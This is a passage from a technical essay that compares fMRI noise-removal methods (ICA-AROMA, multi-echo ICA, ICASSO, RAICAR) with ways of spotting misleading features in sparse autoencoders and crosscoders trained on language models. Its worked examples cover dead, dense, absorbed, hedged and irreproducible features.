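Many researchers used AROMA through fMRIPrep, a program for the standard early steps of fMRI analysis. fMRIPrep's developers, NiPreps, removed AROMA in version 23.1 because they considered it outside the scope of a minimal program. The original AROMA code has had little support since. In the forum thread *Using ICA-AROMA after preprocessing*, a colleague of the code's owner wrote that the owner was making no effort to maintain it. The colleague advised running fMRIPrep twice, using an old version to get AROMA's time courses and a new version for everything else.

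A separate program, fMRIPost-AROMA, now does this job. According to NIH's *fMRIPost-AROMA on Biowulf*, it replaces the old built-in version and works on scans that fMRIPrep or similar software has already processed. fMRIPost-AROMA's *Usage Notes* still describe a version numbered below 0.1. The program requires images aligned to a particular standard brain with 2 mm voxels, and it can stop with an error if it labels every component the same way. Researchers still include AROMA in comparisons, such as *Denoising strategies of functional connectivity MRI data*, which covers brain diseases with and without visible lesions.

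### Recording several echoes

Multi-echo ICA uses a property of the BOLD signal that ordinary scans don't record. After the scanner excites a slice, the signal fades within a fraction of a second:

S = S₀ × exp(−R₂* × TE)

The echo time, TE, is the delay between excitation and recording. S₀ is the signal's initial strength, and R₂* is the rate at which the signal decays. Deoxygenated haemoglobin makes the signal decay faster, so R₂* falls when neural activity brings in oxygenated blood.

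Most other disturbances change S₀, the initial signal, rather than how fast the signal fades. If the head moves, a voxel may contain more or less tissue than before, or the scanner may excite the same tissue again too soon. A heartbeat can push blood that the scanner has not yet excited into the slice.

Taking the logarithm gives ln S = ln S₀ − R₂* × TE. For small changes, this means

dS/S ≈ dS₀/S₀ − dR₂* × TE

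A change in S₀ therefore alters the signal by the same percentage at every echo time, while a change in R₂* has an effect proportional to the echo time. The table shows a fairly strong BOLD response, with dR₂* = −0.5 per second, next to a 1% change in S₀ and a mixture of half of each:

| Echo time | BOLD change | S₀ change | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ms | 0.75% | 1% | 0.88% |
| 30 ms | 1.50% | 1% | 1.25% |
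| 45 ms | 2.25% | 1% | 1.63% |

An ordinary scan records one echo, often at around 30 ms. If a voxel brightens by 1.5%, the scan can't show whether S₀ or R₂* changed. A multi-echo scan records the same slice several times after one excitation. The scans in *Compulsive sexual behavior*, for instance, recorded echoes at 12, 28, 44 and 60 ms.

The echo-time test doesn't depend on how fast the component fluctuates, so aliasing matters much less. Even if a pulse that changes S₀ shows up as a slow wave, all the echoes in each image come from the same moment in the heartbeat, and the pulse changes them by the same percentage.

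### Kappa and rho

*Valenced tactile information is evoked by neutral visual cues following emotional learning*, a study that used multi-echo ICA, describes the method's main steps. The software combines the echoes into one dataset, reduces it to its strongest patterns and runs spatial ICA. It then measures how strongly each component appears in each echo and fits two models to those strengths. The strength grows in proportion to echo time in one model and stays constant in the other.

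Each fit produces an F-score for each voxel:

F = (total − error) × (number of echoes − 1) / error

"Total" is the sum of the squared strengths, and "error" is the sum of the squared differences from the model. Suppose a component changes one voxel by 1.0%, 1.2% and 2.2% at 15, 30 and 45 ms. The total is 7.28. The best proportional line predicts 0.71%, 1.43% and 2.14%, which leaves an error of 0.137 and gives F ≈ 104. The best constant is 1.47%, which leaves an error of 0.827 and gives F ≈ 16, so the voxel behaves much more like BOLD.

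The software averages these scores over the brain, giving most weight to the voxels where the component is strongest. The average is called kappa for the proportional model and rho for the constant model. According to *A Comparison of Single- and Multi-Echo Processing of Functional MRI Data*, the software keeps a component only if it fits the proportional model well and the constant model poorly. The software derives the cut-offs from the scan itself. tedana, the current open-source program, does this by ranking the components by score and finding the bend where the curve flattens out.

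Echo time can also help before ICA begins. *Improving effect size estimation and statistical power with multi-echo fMRI* explains that ordinary software uses assumptions about how noise is distributed to set the number of patterns to keep. Multi-echo software can instead use each pattern's behaviour across the echoes to drop those that resemble neither BOLD nor a change in S₀.

The same paper tested the method on two tasks in which people thought about the minds of others. Multi-echo ICA raised the estimated group effects by a median of 24% in the brain regions usually linked to such thinking. People involved in developing the method ran the test, but it has an advantage over a comparison with hand labels because the researchers knew when each task occurred, and removing neural signal should have made the effects smaller.

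Multi-echo ICA doesn't make every scan usable. *Investigating dynamic brain functional redundancy as a mechanism of cognitive reserve* excluded seven people who had moved by more than 2.5 mm or 2.5 degrees, then used tedana on 294 others.

### BOLD-like noise and uncertain components

The equation tests whether a fluctuation comes from R₂*, but neural activity is only one cause of changes in R₂*. Breathing is the most important other cause. When carbon dioxide widens the vessels, the amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin falls, just as it does after neural activity, so the resulting component has a high kappa and a low rho. The component is correctly labelled "BOLD" even though it is not neural. More echoes would not separate the two kinds of fluctuation, because they have the same physical form.

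The slow oscillations that Tong and Frederick found travelling with the blood could also pass the echo-time test, if they change the blood's oxygen content. Some motion could pass too, because nodding changes the magnetic field near the sinuses, which alters how quickly the signal fades. Raters still need the component's map to recognise such cases, and breathing effects that cover the whole brain may not form a separate component.

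Noise in the measurements makes both scores unreliable for small components. tedana's standard rules label some of these "uncertain". *How much is "enough"?*, a study of children watching videos, notes that ICA-based methods often misclassify them, so its researchers reviewed the components and relabelled some by hand. In *Tactile force evokes a biphasic BOLD response in ipsilateral primary somatosensory cortex*, researchers classified the components manually, using echo time together with the map, the spectrum and the noise in the time course.

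Recording extra echoes also takes scanning time, and Griffanti and colleagues point out that this limits how fine or how fast the images can be. The scans in *Compulsive sexual behavior* had voxels 3.75 mm wide and took 2.47 seconds per image, while the Human Connectome Project's single-echo scans have 2 mm voxels and take 0.72 seconds. And the method can't be applied to the many existing scans that recorded only one echo.

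### Recognising artifacts or testing the signal

AROMA removes known artifacts and keeps everything else, so an unfamiliar scanner fault stays in the data unless it resembles motion. Multi-echo ICA keeps components that grow with echo time as BOLD does, so it can reject a fault that nobody has described before, provided the fault doesn't grow in the same way. Its mistakes are therefore more predictable. They should mainly involve real changes in blood oxygen that have no neural cause, and components too weak to test.

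AROMA's fitted line and CICADA's rules are both based on human judgements about what noise looks like, so their agreement with raters is not fully independent evidence of accuracy. The prediction behind kappa comes from the physics of the scanner, and a component could fail it even if every rater thought it looked neural. Echo time is therefore a useful check on hand labels, but only for whether a component is BOLD.

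## Signs of degenerate features in learned dictionaries

SAE researchers have no physical test comparable to varying echo time, so they usually start with simple statistics: how often a feature is active, whether its decoder vector resembles another feature's, and where in a text it activates. An odd value is only a reason to look closer, since training may have failed, the activations may contain something mechanical that resembles a scanner artifact, or the model may represent something in an unexpected way.

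### Dead and very rare features

Dead features are the easiest to find, because they can be identified by counting activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests an activation density below 0.01% as a possible cut-off. A dead feature can't mislead anyone about what the model represents, but it wastes dictionary capacity. The remaining features then have to represent more and may mix concepts.

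The same survey lists three causes: poor starting weights, a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training, and competition from features that already cover the common patterns. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found another cause that is much more like a scanner fault. In some networks, a few entries of the activation have a large and nearly constant value for every input. Let μ be the average activation and w a feature's encoder vector (its row of W). At the start of training, the feature's score before ReLU is

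w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, no input can raise the score above zero, and the feature is dead before training begins. If it is large and positive, the feature is active on every input. For example, if one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1, a weight of 0.01 on that entry adds about 10 to every score, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10.

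The researchers measure this offset by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. The expected share of features that ReLU keeps at zero from the start is

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. This gives almost no dead features at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. TopK SAEs lose even more features, because those with the largest constant term win the competition on every input. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with deaths from ReLU and 0.89 with deaths from TopK.

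The SAE's bias can learn the offset during training, but only slowly. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of features were still dead after two million steps. Subtracting the average activation beforehand (centring) reduced dead features at the start of training from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Centring also improved the surviving features. On ESM3, a protein model, a centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 features captured 73.

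This offset closely resembles a scanner artifact. It is present in the data but has little to do with any particular input, and centring (subtracting the mean) removes it, a standard preprocessing step that fMRI researchers also use before ICA. Centring is not always enough, however. On Evo1, a genome model, 73% of features were dead at the start even after centring, because four of the 4,096 principal directions held 99% of the variance.

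Dead features are less of a problem in language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% of features are dead in standard ReLU SAEs with around 4,000 features, and almost none are dead with a revised training method. Many dead features in a language model's SAE are therefore better evidence about how the SAE was trained than about the language model.

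Very rare features are harder to judge, because they can result from poor training or correctly represent something rare in the data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data, found that many features counted as dead still activated occasionally, and took this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution. In the more realistic artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, however, the rarest true directions were active in only about three samples per million, so even a perfect dictionary would have contained features that looked dead.

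Descriptions of rare features are also hard to test. If a feature is active on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no activations. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that even a wrong description can score perfectly on such a sample by always predicting that the feature is inactive.

### Dense features and the retraining test

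SAE training is supposed to produce features that are active on few tokens, so dense features, which are active on 10–50% of them, look like failures. Some developers have added penalties to get rid of them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether dense features come from the training procedure or from the model.

They trained an SAE on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and identified the subspace that its dense features spanned. They then set the part of every activation in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on what remained. If training produces dense features regardless of the data, the new SAE should have had about as many as the old one, but it had far fewer. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, and dense features still appeared. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768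 features. The number of dense features also levelled off early in training, and longer training did not reduce it.

The experiment shows that dense features depend on something in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, removing from a scan all the directions affected by head motion would leave ICA with fewer motion components to find. A constant offset could also pass the test. Sun and colleagues report that one group of very dense features points in nearly the same direction as the SAE's bias vector, or exactly opposite to it. The decoder adds this vector to every reconstruction, so these features may do little more than correct it. Better evidence comes from what individual dense features do.

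### Opposite pairs

Many dense features come in pairs whose vectors point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. If e is a feature's encoder vector and d its decoder vector, the score of feature i is

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of −0.96 between their encoder vectors and −0.95 between their decoder vectors. The product of these similarities is 0.91, so both features score at least 0.91. Two near-identical features would also score high, but the researchers found that scores close to 1 came only from opposite pairs. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2.

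These pairs arise because an SAE's strengths can't be negative. If the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative along one direction, the SAE needs one feature for each sign. If the quantity is rarely close to zero, at least one of the two features must be active on half of the tokens or more. ICA doesn't need a pair, because one component's map can contain both signs. It therefore makes sense to interpret many dense SAE features in pairs rather than individually.

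### What the dense features do

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense features of Gemma-2-2B into six classes, using Gemma Scope, Google's public set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models:

| Class | Test | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Position | rank correlation above 0.4, ignoring sign, with distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | sentence and paragraph position mainly before layer 10, position in the text at all depths |
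| Context-binding | when adding the feature's direction changes the topic of the model's output, the change is the predicted one in over 75% of cases | middle layers |
| Nullspace | over 20% of the encoder vector lies in the ten directions that affect the output least | some regulate how certain the model's predictions are |
| Alphabet | at least 90% of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or suppresses most, share a first letter | dense only in the last layer |
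| Meaningful-word | predictable from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb (AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance) | early layers |
| Principal component | cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | one opposite pair, with no clear meaning |

The position test used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. The researchers projected every activation onto a feature's decoder vector and used a rank correlation to check whether the result rose or fell steadily with distance from the boundary. A rank correlation compares only the order of values, so the relationship doesn't have to be linear. They set the threshold at 0.4 because clear groups of features stood out above it. Line breaks are only a rough marker of new paragraphs, but extra line breaks didn't affect a paragraph feature the researchers examined, so it seems to follow real paragraph structure.

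Position features, like head-motion components, are real but usually irrelevant to what the researcher is looking for. Head motion doesn't help the brain do its work, but a language model does use position, since predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the text is. Position is therefore an unwanted source only for some purposes, much as altered blood flow is noise in one fMRI study and signal in another.

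Context-binding features would mislead anyone who expected each feature to have one fixed label. In one text, a pair of these features in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. To test whether the pairs affect the output, the researchers added one feature's direction while the model continued a text, then asked a second language model which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the second model answered "unclear" 2–5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% of the time when they came from other texts. The features may track whichever topic is currently active, although the researchers can't rule out an abstract meaning that is hard to put into words.

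The nullspace features have the best-supported explanation. A language model's last step multiplies the activation by a large matrix to score each possible next token. Activations are large along some directions that have almost no effect on these scores. In the last layer, only 0.4% of features met the nullspace criterion, but three quarters of those were dense, making up 40% of the layer's dense features.

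A direction that has no direct effect on the token scores can still make a prediction less certain, because the model divides the activation by its overall size before computing the scores. Suppose the part of the activation that affects the scores has length 3, and the part that doesn't, at a right angle to it, has length 4. The total length is 5, so the division shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Without the other part, it would be 1. If the top token leads its only rival by 1.2 points with the other part present, it leads by 2 points without it, and its probability rises from 77% to 88%.

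Sun and colleagues tested this mechanism by removing the information along individual nullspace features. Removing one pair had a much larger effect than removing 50 randomly chosen features, and it made the predictions more certain. When they held the divisor at its original value, the effect shrank substantially, as expected under this mechanism. The tokens that activate this pair have no obvious theme, so it would have looked like noise if judged by its activations alone.

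Even so, the taxonomy explains less than half of the dense features. The researchers chose its cut-offs partly for illustration, and a few features met the criteria for two classes. They suspect that some of the remaining dense features are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Others may span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions, because features nearly always active together can be recombined with little loss. The study also focuses on one small model, with a single SAE per layer. High density alone does not justify discarding a feature, but most dense features still have no established meaning.

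### Large activations at the first token

In many language models, the activation at the first token of a text is many times larger than at other tokens. Other tokens attend strongly to it regardless of its meaning, so researchers call it an attention sink. Simon and colleagues distinguish these outliers, which occur at particular tokens, from the constant offset that causes dead features.

Training strongly favors devoting SAE features to the first token because the loss squares the error. If a text has 1,024 tokens and the first activation is 50 times as long as the rest, that one token accounts for about 71% of the total squared length. The dictionary could then have a high explained variance while reconstructing the rest of the text badly. A feature active only at that token would have a density of about 0.1%, which is neither dense nor dead, so counting activations wouldn't reveal it.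 Researchers can find such features by checking where they activate, and can recalculate explained variance without the first token.

The first token's large activation resembles the spike that a component may show in the first images of a scan, before the scanner has settled. Researchers can leave out the first token, just as they can discard those images, but its large activation may have a function. Simon and colleagues cite work in which attention sinks help stabilise training by rescaling the model's activations. Sun and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that nullspace features with no effect on certainty may carry the attention-sink signal.

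### Near-duplicate features

Two features can have similar decoder vectors and so add almost the same thing to the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang looked for such pairs in more than 600 SAEs, using a cosine similarity above 0.7 as their main cut-off. In the median SAE, the quarter of features that contributed most to the total activation had 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates. These features also had slightly worse descriptions. A language model ranked three text examples by activation strength, using only a feature's description. It got the order right for 61.8% of the questions about these features and 64.1% of the questions about the rest.

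SAE training discourages features with matching decoder vectors only if their encoder vectors also match, because merging two features reduces the sparsity penalty only when they always activate together. An SAE can therefore keep several features that write the same thing in different contexts, a pattern Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. For example, it might have one feature for colour in descriptions of women and another for colour at the start of a sentence, rather than a single colour feature. A researcher tracing the model's use of colour would then find a different feature in each context.

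The worked example compares two features from Pythia-160M, a small open model. One is active around "the" and the other around possessives such as "whose". The two features' decoder vectors have a similarity of 0.74, but their encoder vectors have a similarity of only 0.21. The features were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only seven times together. When the researchers added each feature's vector at positions where neither feature was active, both raised the score of the same test token by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61). Their effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

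This shows that the features have similar effects, but it is less clear whether one of them is redundant. A similarity of 0.74 means the vectors are 42 degrees apart, and treating the two kinds of word separately could be useful to the model. Imaging raters face a related problem when ICA splits the sagittal sinus into several components, but they can see from a picture of the vein that the parts belong together.

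Two recent training methods would treat this pair differently. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) penalises similarity only between features that are active on the same input, so it would rarely affect this pair. *C²R* (2026) compares each feature with its nearest neighbour among the decoder vectors and weights the penalty by their squared similarity, which is about 0.55 for this pair. It sets the weight to zero when the similarity is negative, so it does not penalise opposite pairs.

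### Absorption

Some faults don't show up in any of these statistics. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes features that have a clear meaning and a normal density but fail to activate on some tokens that clearly fit that meaning.

The main example is a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that appears to mean "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", where a more specific feature for that word is active instead. The model can still spell "short", so it must still represent the word's first letter somewhere.

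The researchers found the "starts with S" direction in the activations by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled examples. The "short" feature's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature activates about five times as strongly on the word "short" as the main feature usually does on S words, so it contributes roughly the same amount of "starts with S".

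They then removed the "short" feature and measured how well the model could name the first letter. Removing this feature had a far larger effect than removing any other. The effect was no longer significant when they deleted the "starts with S" part of the feature's vector beforehand. The "short" feature had therefore absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let s and w be two perpendicular vectors of length 1 that stand for "starts with S" and "short", and suppose the activation is s + w. The SAE can reconstruct it in two ways:

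- With separate features for s and w, each has strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ.
- With one combined feature, the vector is (s + w)/√2 and the strength is √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. The second works only if the "starts with S" feature stays off, since otherwise the reconstruction would include s twice. In a TopK SAE, the combined feature uses one of the k places instead of two. This advantage arises whenever one concept always implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

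A person who looks only at the feature's strongest examples won't notice, because they all start with S. The test has to begin from the concept instead:

1. Train a probe to recognise the concept from labelled examples.
2. Find the feature, or small group of features, that best matches it.
3. Collect tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features is active.
4. Remove the other active features one at a time, and check whether a single one clearly matters most and points partly in the probe's direction.

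The second step allows for groups of features because a concept can split into several features harmlessly. For example, one SAE had separate features for words beginning with "L" and "l". Both are easy to recognise, and together they cover all the words beginning with that letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wide and very sparse dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature takes over. *SAEBench* (2025) found that the main feature often stays weakly active while several others make up the difference, so its revised measure records what fraction of the concept the other features carry. Both measures require labelled examples, which are easy to get for first letters but much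 harder for a concept such as deception, where a missed case would matter more.

### Hedging

Narrowing a dictionary reduces absorption but causes a different fault, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When an SAE has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, it mixes part of one concept into the feature for the other.

One of their artificial cases, an SAE with a single feature and no bias, shows why. The data contain f₁ alone on 30% of inputs, f₁ + f₂ on 10%, and nothing on the rest, where f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. A feature that points along f₁ misses f₂ every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.10. The direction that minimises the error is about 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂, which lowers it to 0.07. The SAE therefore reconstructs the data better with a mixed feature than with a pure one. If two concepts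 tend not to occur together, the second has a negative coefficient in the mixture.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty or limit | reconstruction error |
| Concepts with their own feature | both | only one |
| Relation between the concepts | one implies the other | any correlation |
| Effect on the general feature | its encoder misses some cases, its decoder vector stays correct | encoder and decoder both contain the mixture |
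| Worse when the dictionary is | wider | narrower |

A hedged feature contains part of a concept that has no feature of its own, and it may look only a little noisy. To detect hedging, the researchers add 64 new features to a trained SAE and continue training it. They also continue training a copy without the new features on the same tokens. If an old feature contained part of a concept that now has its own feature, its decoder vector should shift along the new feature's direction. The researchers measure this shift and subtract the shift along 64 random directions.

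This test showed hedging in every SAE examined for Gemma-2-2B, across sizes from 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 features and below. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, were designed to prevent absorption, but their small inner dictionaries make hedging worse. Adjusting the weight of each level can improve the balance between absorption and hedging, but it doesn't eliminate either.

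### The wrong sparsity level

Someone training an SAE also has to choose its L0, the average number of features active per token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct range, outside which the SAE learns the wrong features. Researchers have often treated the choice as a trade-off in which fewer active features are easier to interpret but reconstruct the data less well.

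They generated artificial data from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, it still found many of them, but at 5, every learned feature was a mixture of true features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE also had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than a dictionary built from the true features (4.88), so a researcher choosing between them by error would have rejected the correct dictionary.

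As in hedging, the cause is a shortage, but of features that can be active at once rather than of features in total. When the SAE can't activate a feature for every concept present, it reconstructs its input better by mixing concepts that often occur together into the features it does activate. Starting training at a low L0 also does lasting damage. SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and moved to 11 during training recovered the true features, but those that started at 2 never fully did.

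Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a test based on the decoder vectors. Features that mix the same concepts have more similar vectors, so the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of vectors should be lowest near the correct L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Features from SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also best at picking out known concepts. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their features may be more mixed than they appear.

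The test is better at ruling out bad values of L0 than at finding the best one. In one layer of Gemma, the average hardly changed over a wide range of values. The right value may also differ between features. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to have become purer while others had become more mixed. The absorption study found the cleanest first-letter features at an L0 of only 25–100, depending on the layer, but warns against treating this as an optimum because results varied by letter. Choosing L0 is similar to choosing K, the number of components, in ICA, where changing K can split or merge brain networks.

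### False model-specific features in crosscoders

A crosscoder is a dictionary that represents two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Each feature has one strength per token but two decoder vectors, one for each model. If the base model's vector is close to zero, chat training seems to have introduced the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that many such features already existed in the base model.

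The original crosscoder penalises each feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two vectors. This causes two kinds of error, one of which is *complete shrinkage*, where the penalty removes a weak contribution. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and its vectors should have length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Minimising the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the length shortens each vector by λ/2. With λ = 0.6, the lengths become 0.7 and 0, so a feature that both models share looks exclusive to the chat model.

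In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents a shared concept twice, with one feature for each model. At strength 1, a single shared feature with two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. Two separate features with one such vector each also have a total penalty of 2λ, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues test for both errors with latent scaling. For a feature that seems to be chat-only, they find the multiple of its contribution to the chat model that best fits the base model's activations, then divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. They detect shrinkage by comparing the feature with the base model's reconstruction error, and decoupling by comparing it with the reconstruction itself.

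Most of the 3,176 chat-only features that the original type of crosscoder produced for Gemma-2-2B failed this test, while most of those from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK does not directly penalize vector length. It also limits the number of active features, and two separate features count twice toward that limit, where a shared one would count once.

The researchers also checked whether the features affect behaviour. They added features' chat-model contributions to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much this narrowed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most chat-specific by vector length closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, vector length did not identify the important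 features, but latent scaling did.

Even the BatchTopK crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that is new in the chat model from an old one that has become active in different places. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model in advance and fixes the other model's vectors for those features at exactly zero. Shrinkage therefore can't create the zeros, but the other model may not lack the concept, since the crosscoder could represent a shared concept with one reserved feature for each model. Latent scaling or a similar check would still be useful.

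## Whether a component reappears when the analysis is repeated

ICA and SAE training both start from random numbers, so they can produce different components or features from the same data on each run. A single run doesn't show which of these would reappear in a second. Imaging researchers have therefore repeated their analyses for more than 20 years, and SAE researchers have recently started to do the same.

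### Why ICA results vary

An ICA algorithm changes its estimate in small steps until no further step makes the components more independent. Where it stops can depend on where it started. In *ICASSO*, Himberg and Hyvärinen (2003) give several reasons why a component may be unreliable. The algorithm may get stuck on a clearly inferior solution. A recording of limited length also contains sampling errors, which remain even if the algorithm finds the best solution for that recording. And because real data never fit the ICA model exactly, several different solutions may be equally good, in which case the components are "simply not well-defined".

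For EEG, *Identifying reliable independent components via split-half comparisons* (2009) adds that training may have stopped too early or used too little data. It compares components from the two halves of a recording.

### ICASSO

ICASSO, the software that Himberg and Hyvärinen wrote, reruns an ICA algorithm and groups the results:

1. Run FastICA many times. Each run uses a new random starting point, a resampled version of the data, or both. Resampling (bootstrapping) means drawing time points at random from the recording, with some appearing more than once and others not at all.
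2. Pool the components from all the runs, and calculate the correlation between every pair, ignoring its sign.
3. Group similar components into clusters.
4. Score each cluster by how tight it is and how far it lies from the others.

A new starting point tests the algorithm, while resampling tests whether the recording contains enough data. The score is

Iq = Σ|rᵢⱼ| / n² − Σ|rᵢₖ| / n(N − n)

where r is a correlation, n is the number of components in the cluster and N is the number in the whole pool. The left-hand sum covers all pairs within the cluster, including each component paired with itself. The right-hand sum covers all pairs of one component inside the cluster and one outside.

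A perfect cluster has an Iq of 1. Suppose a cluster holds one component from each of ten runs. If these components correlate at 0.95 with one another and at 0.05 with components outside the cluster, Iq is 0.955 − 0.05, or about 0.91. If the correlations are 0.5 and 0.15, Iq is 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40.

ICASSO then represents each cluster by its most typical member. Aalto University's *Icasso documentation* describes this member as a more reliable estimate than a component from any single run. The documentation suggests 50 runs for 15 components, which gives 750 estimates to cluster, and puts the practical limit at 1,000–2,000 estimates because clustering is slow. Two SAEs of ordinary size would have many times that number of features, so SAE researchers match features between runs instead of clustering them.

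Himberg and Hyvärinen tested ICASSO on a two-minute recording from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields with sensors around the head. They reduced 122 channels to 20 dimensions and ran FastICA 15 times. The two most reliable clusters were eye movements, and the third was the heartbeat. Two clusters from biting came fifth and sixth, and a digital watch came seventh. They had no explanation for the fourth cluster, which was as repeatable as the first three when they repeated the whole test.

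ICA found the watch in run after run because the watch was giving off a real magnetic signal. A high Iq is evidence that a component isn't a product of the starting point, but not that it comes from the brain.

### RAICAR and repetition across people

RAICAR (Ranking and Averaging Independent Component Analysis by Reproducibility), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2008, matches components directly instead of clustering them. It finds the two most similar maps from different runs, adds the best match from each remaining run, and sets this group aside. It repeats this with the components that are left. A group's reproducibility is the average correlation between its members.

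Researchers repeat the analysis to stabilise results as well as to check them. *The human vestibular cortex*, a study of the brain's balance system, ran ICA 30 times, used a correlation of 0.5 as the cut-off for reproducible components, and averaged the matching maps and time courses.

A fixed cut-off is hard to justify, because reproducibility is much lower when the runs come from different people than when they all use the same scan. *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection* (Pendse, Borsook and Becerra, 2011) replaces the cut-off with a significance test. The test shuffles all the components among the runs and repeats the matching. Copies of the same component then often land in the same run, where the method can't match them, so the shuffled results show how much reproducibility to expect by chance.

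They applied the test to resting scans from 23 people. With one ICA per person, four of eight well-known brain networks were significantly reproducible and two narrowly missed the 5% threshold. They then ran 50 group analyses, each on five randomly chosen people, and all eight networks passed, along with six other patterns. Two groups share about one person on average, so the runs are not fully independent, but this overlap seems too small to explain most of the improvement.

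A component caused by the way one person moved will recur whenever someone reanalyses that scan, but it may not appear in other people's scans. Signal from one patient's epileptic focus would also fail to recur across people, even though it is genuine. Signal from the sagittal sinus is an artifact, but it should recur both when one scan is reanalysed and across people, since everyone has this vein. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that an artifact can be "highly reproducible and yet non-interesting", and they suggest removing obvious artifacts before testing reproducibility.

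Repeating the analysis screens out fitting artifacts but not unwanted sources, so it may be more useful than in brain imaging for SAEs, where fitting artifacts are the greater concern.

### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same part of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights.

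Features have no natural order, so the researchers first paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this test. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

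They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would have no match (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So some features must recur reliably, while others hardly ever do.

Many of the unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a test of how well it predicted the feature's activations. The closest feature in the other SAE was unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.10. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but features with good descriptions did not always recur.

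Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or when more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. These effects help explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with a penalty, found that over 90% of features were shared.

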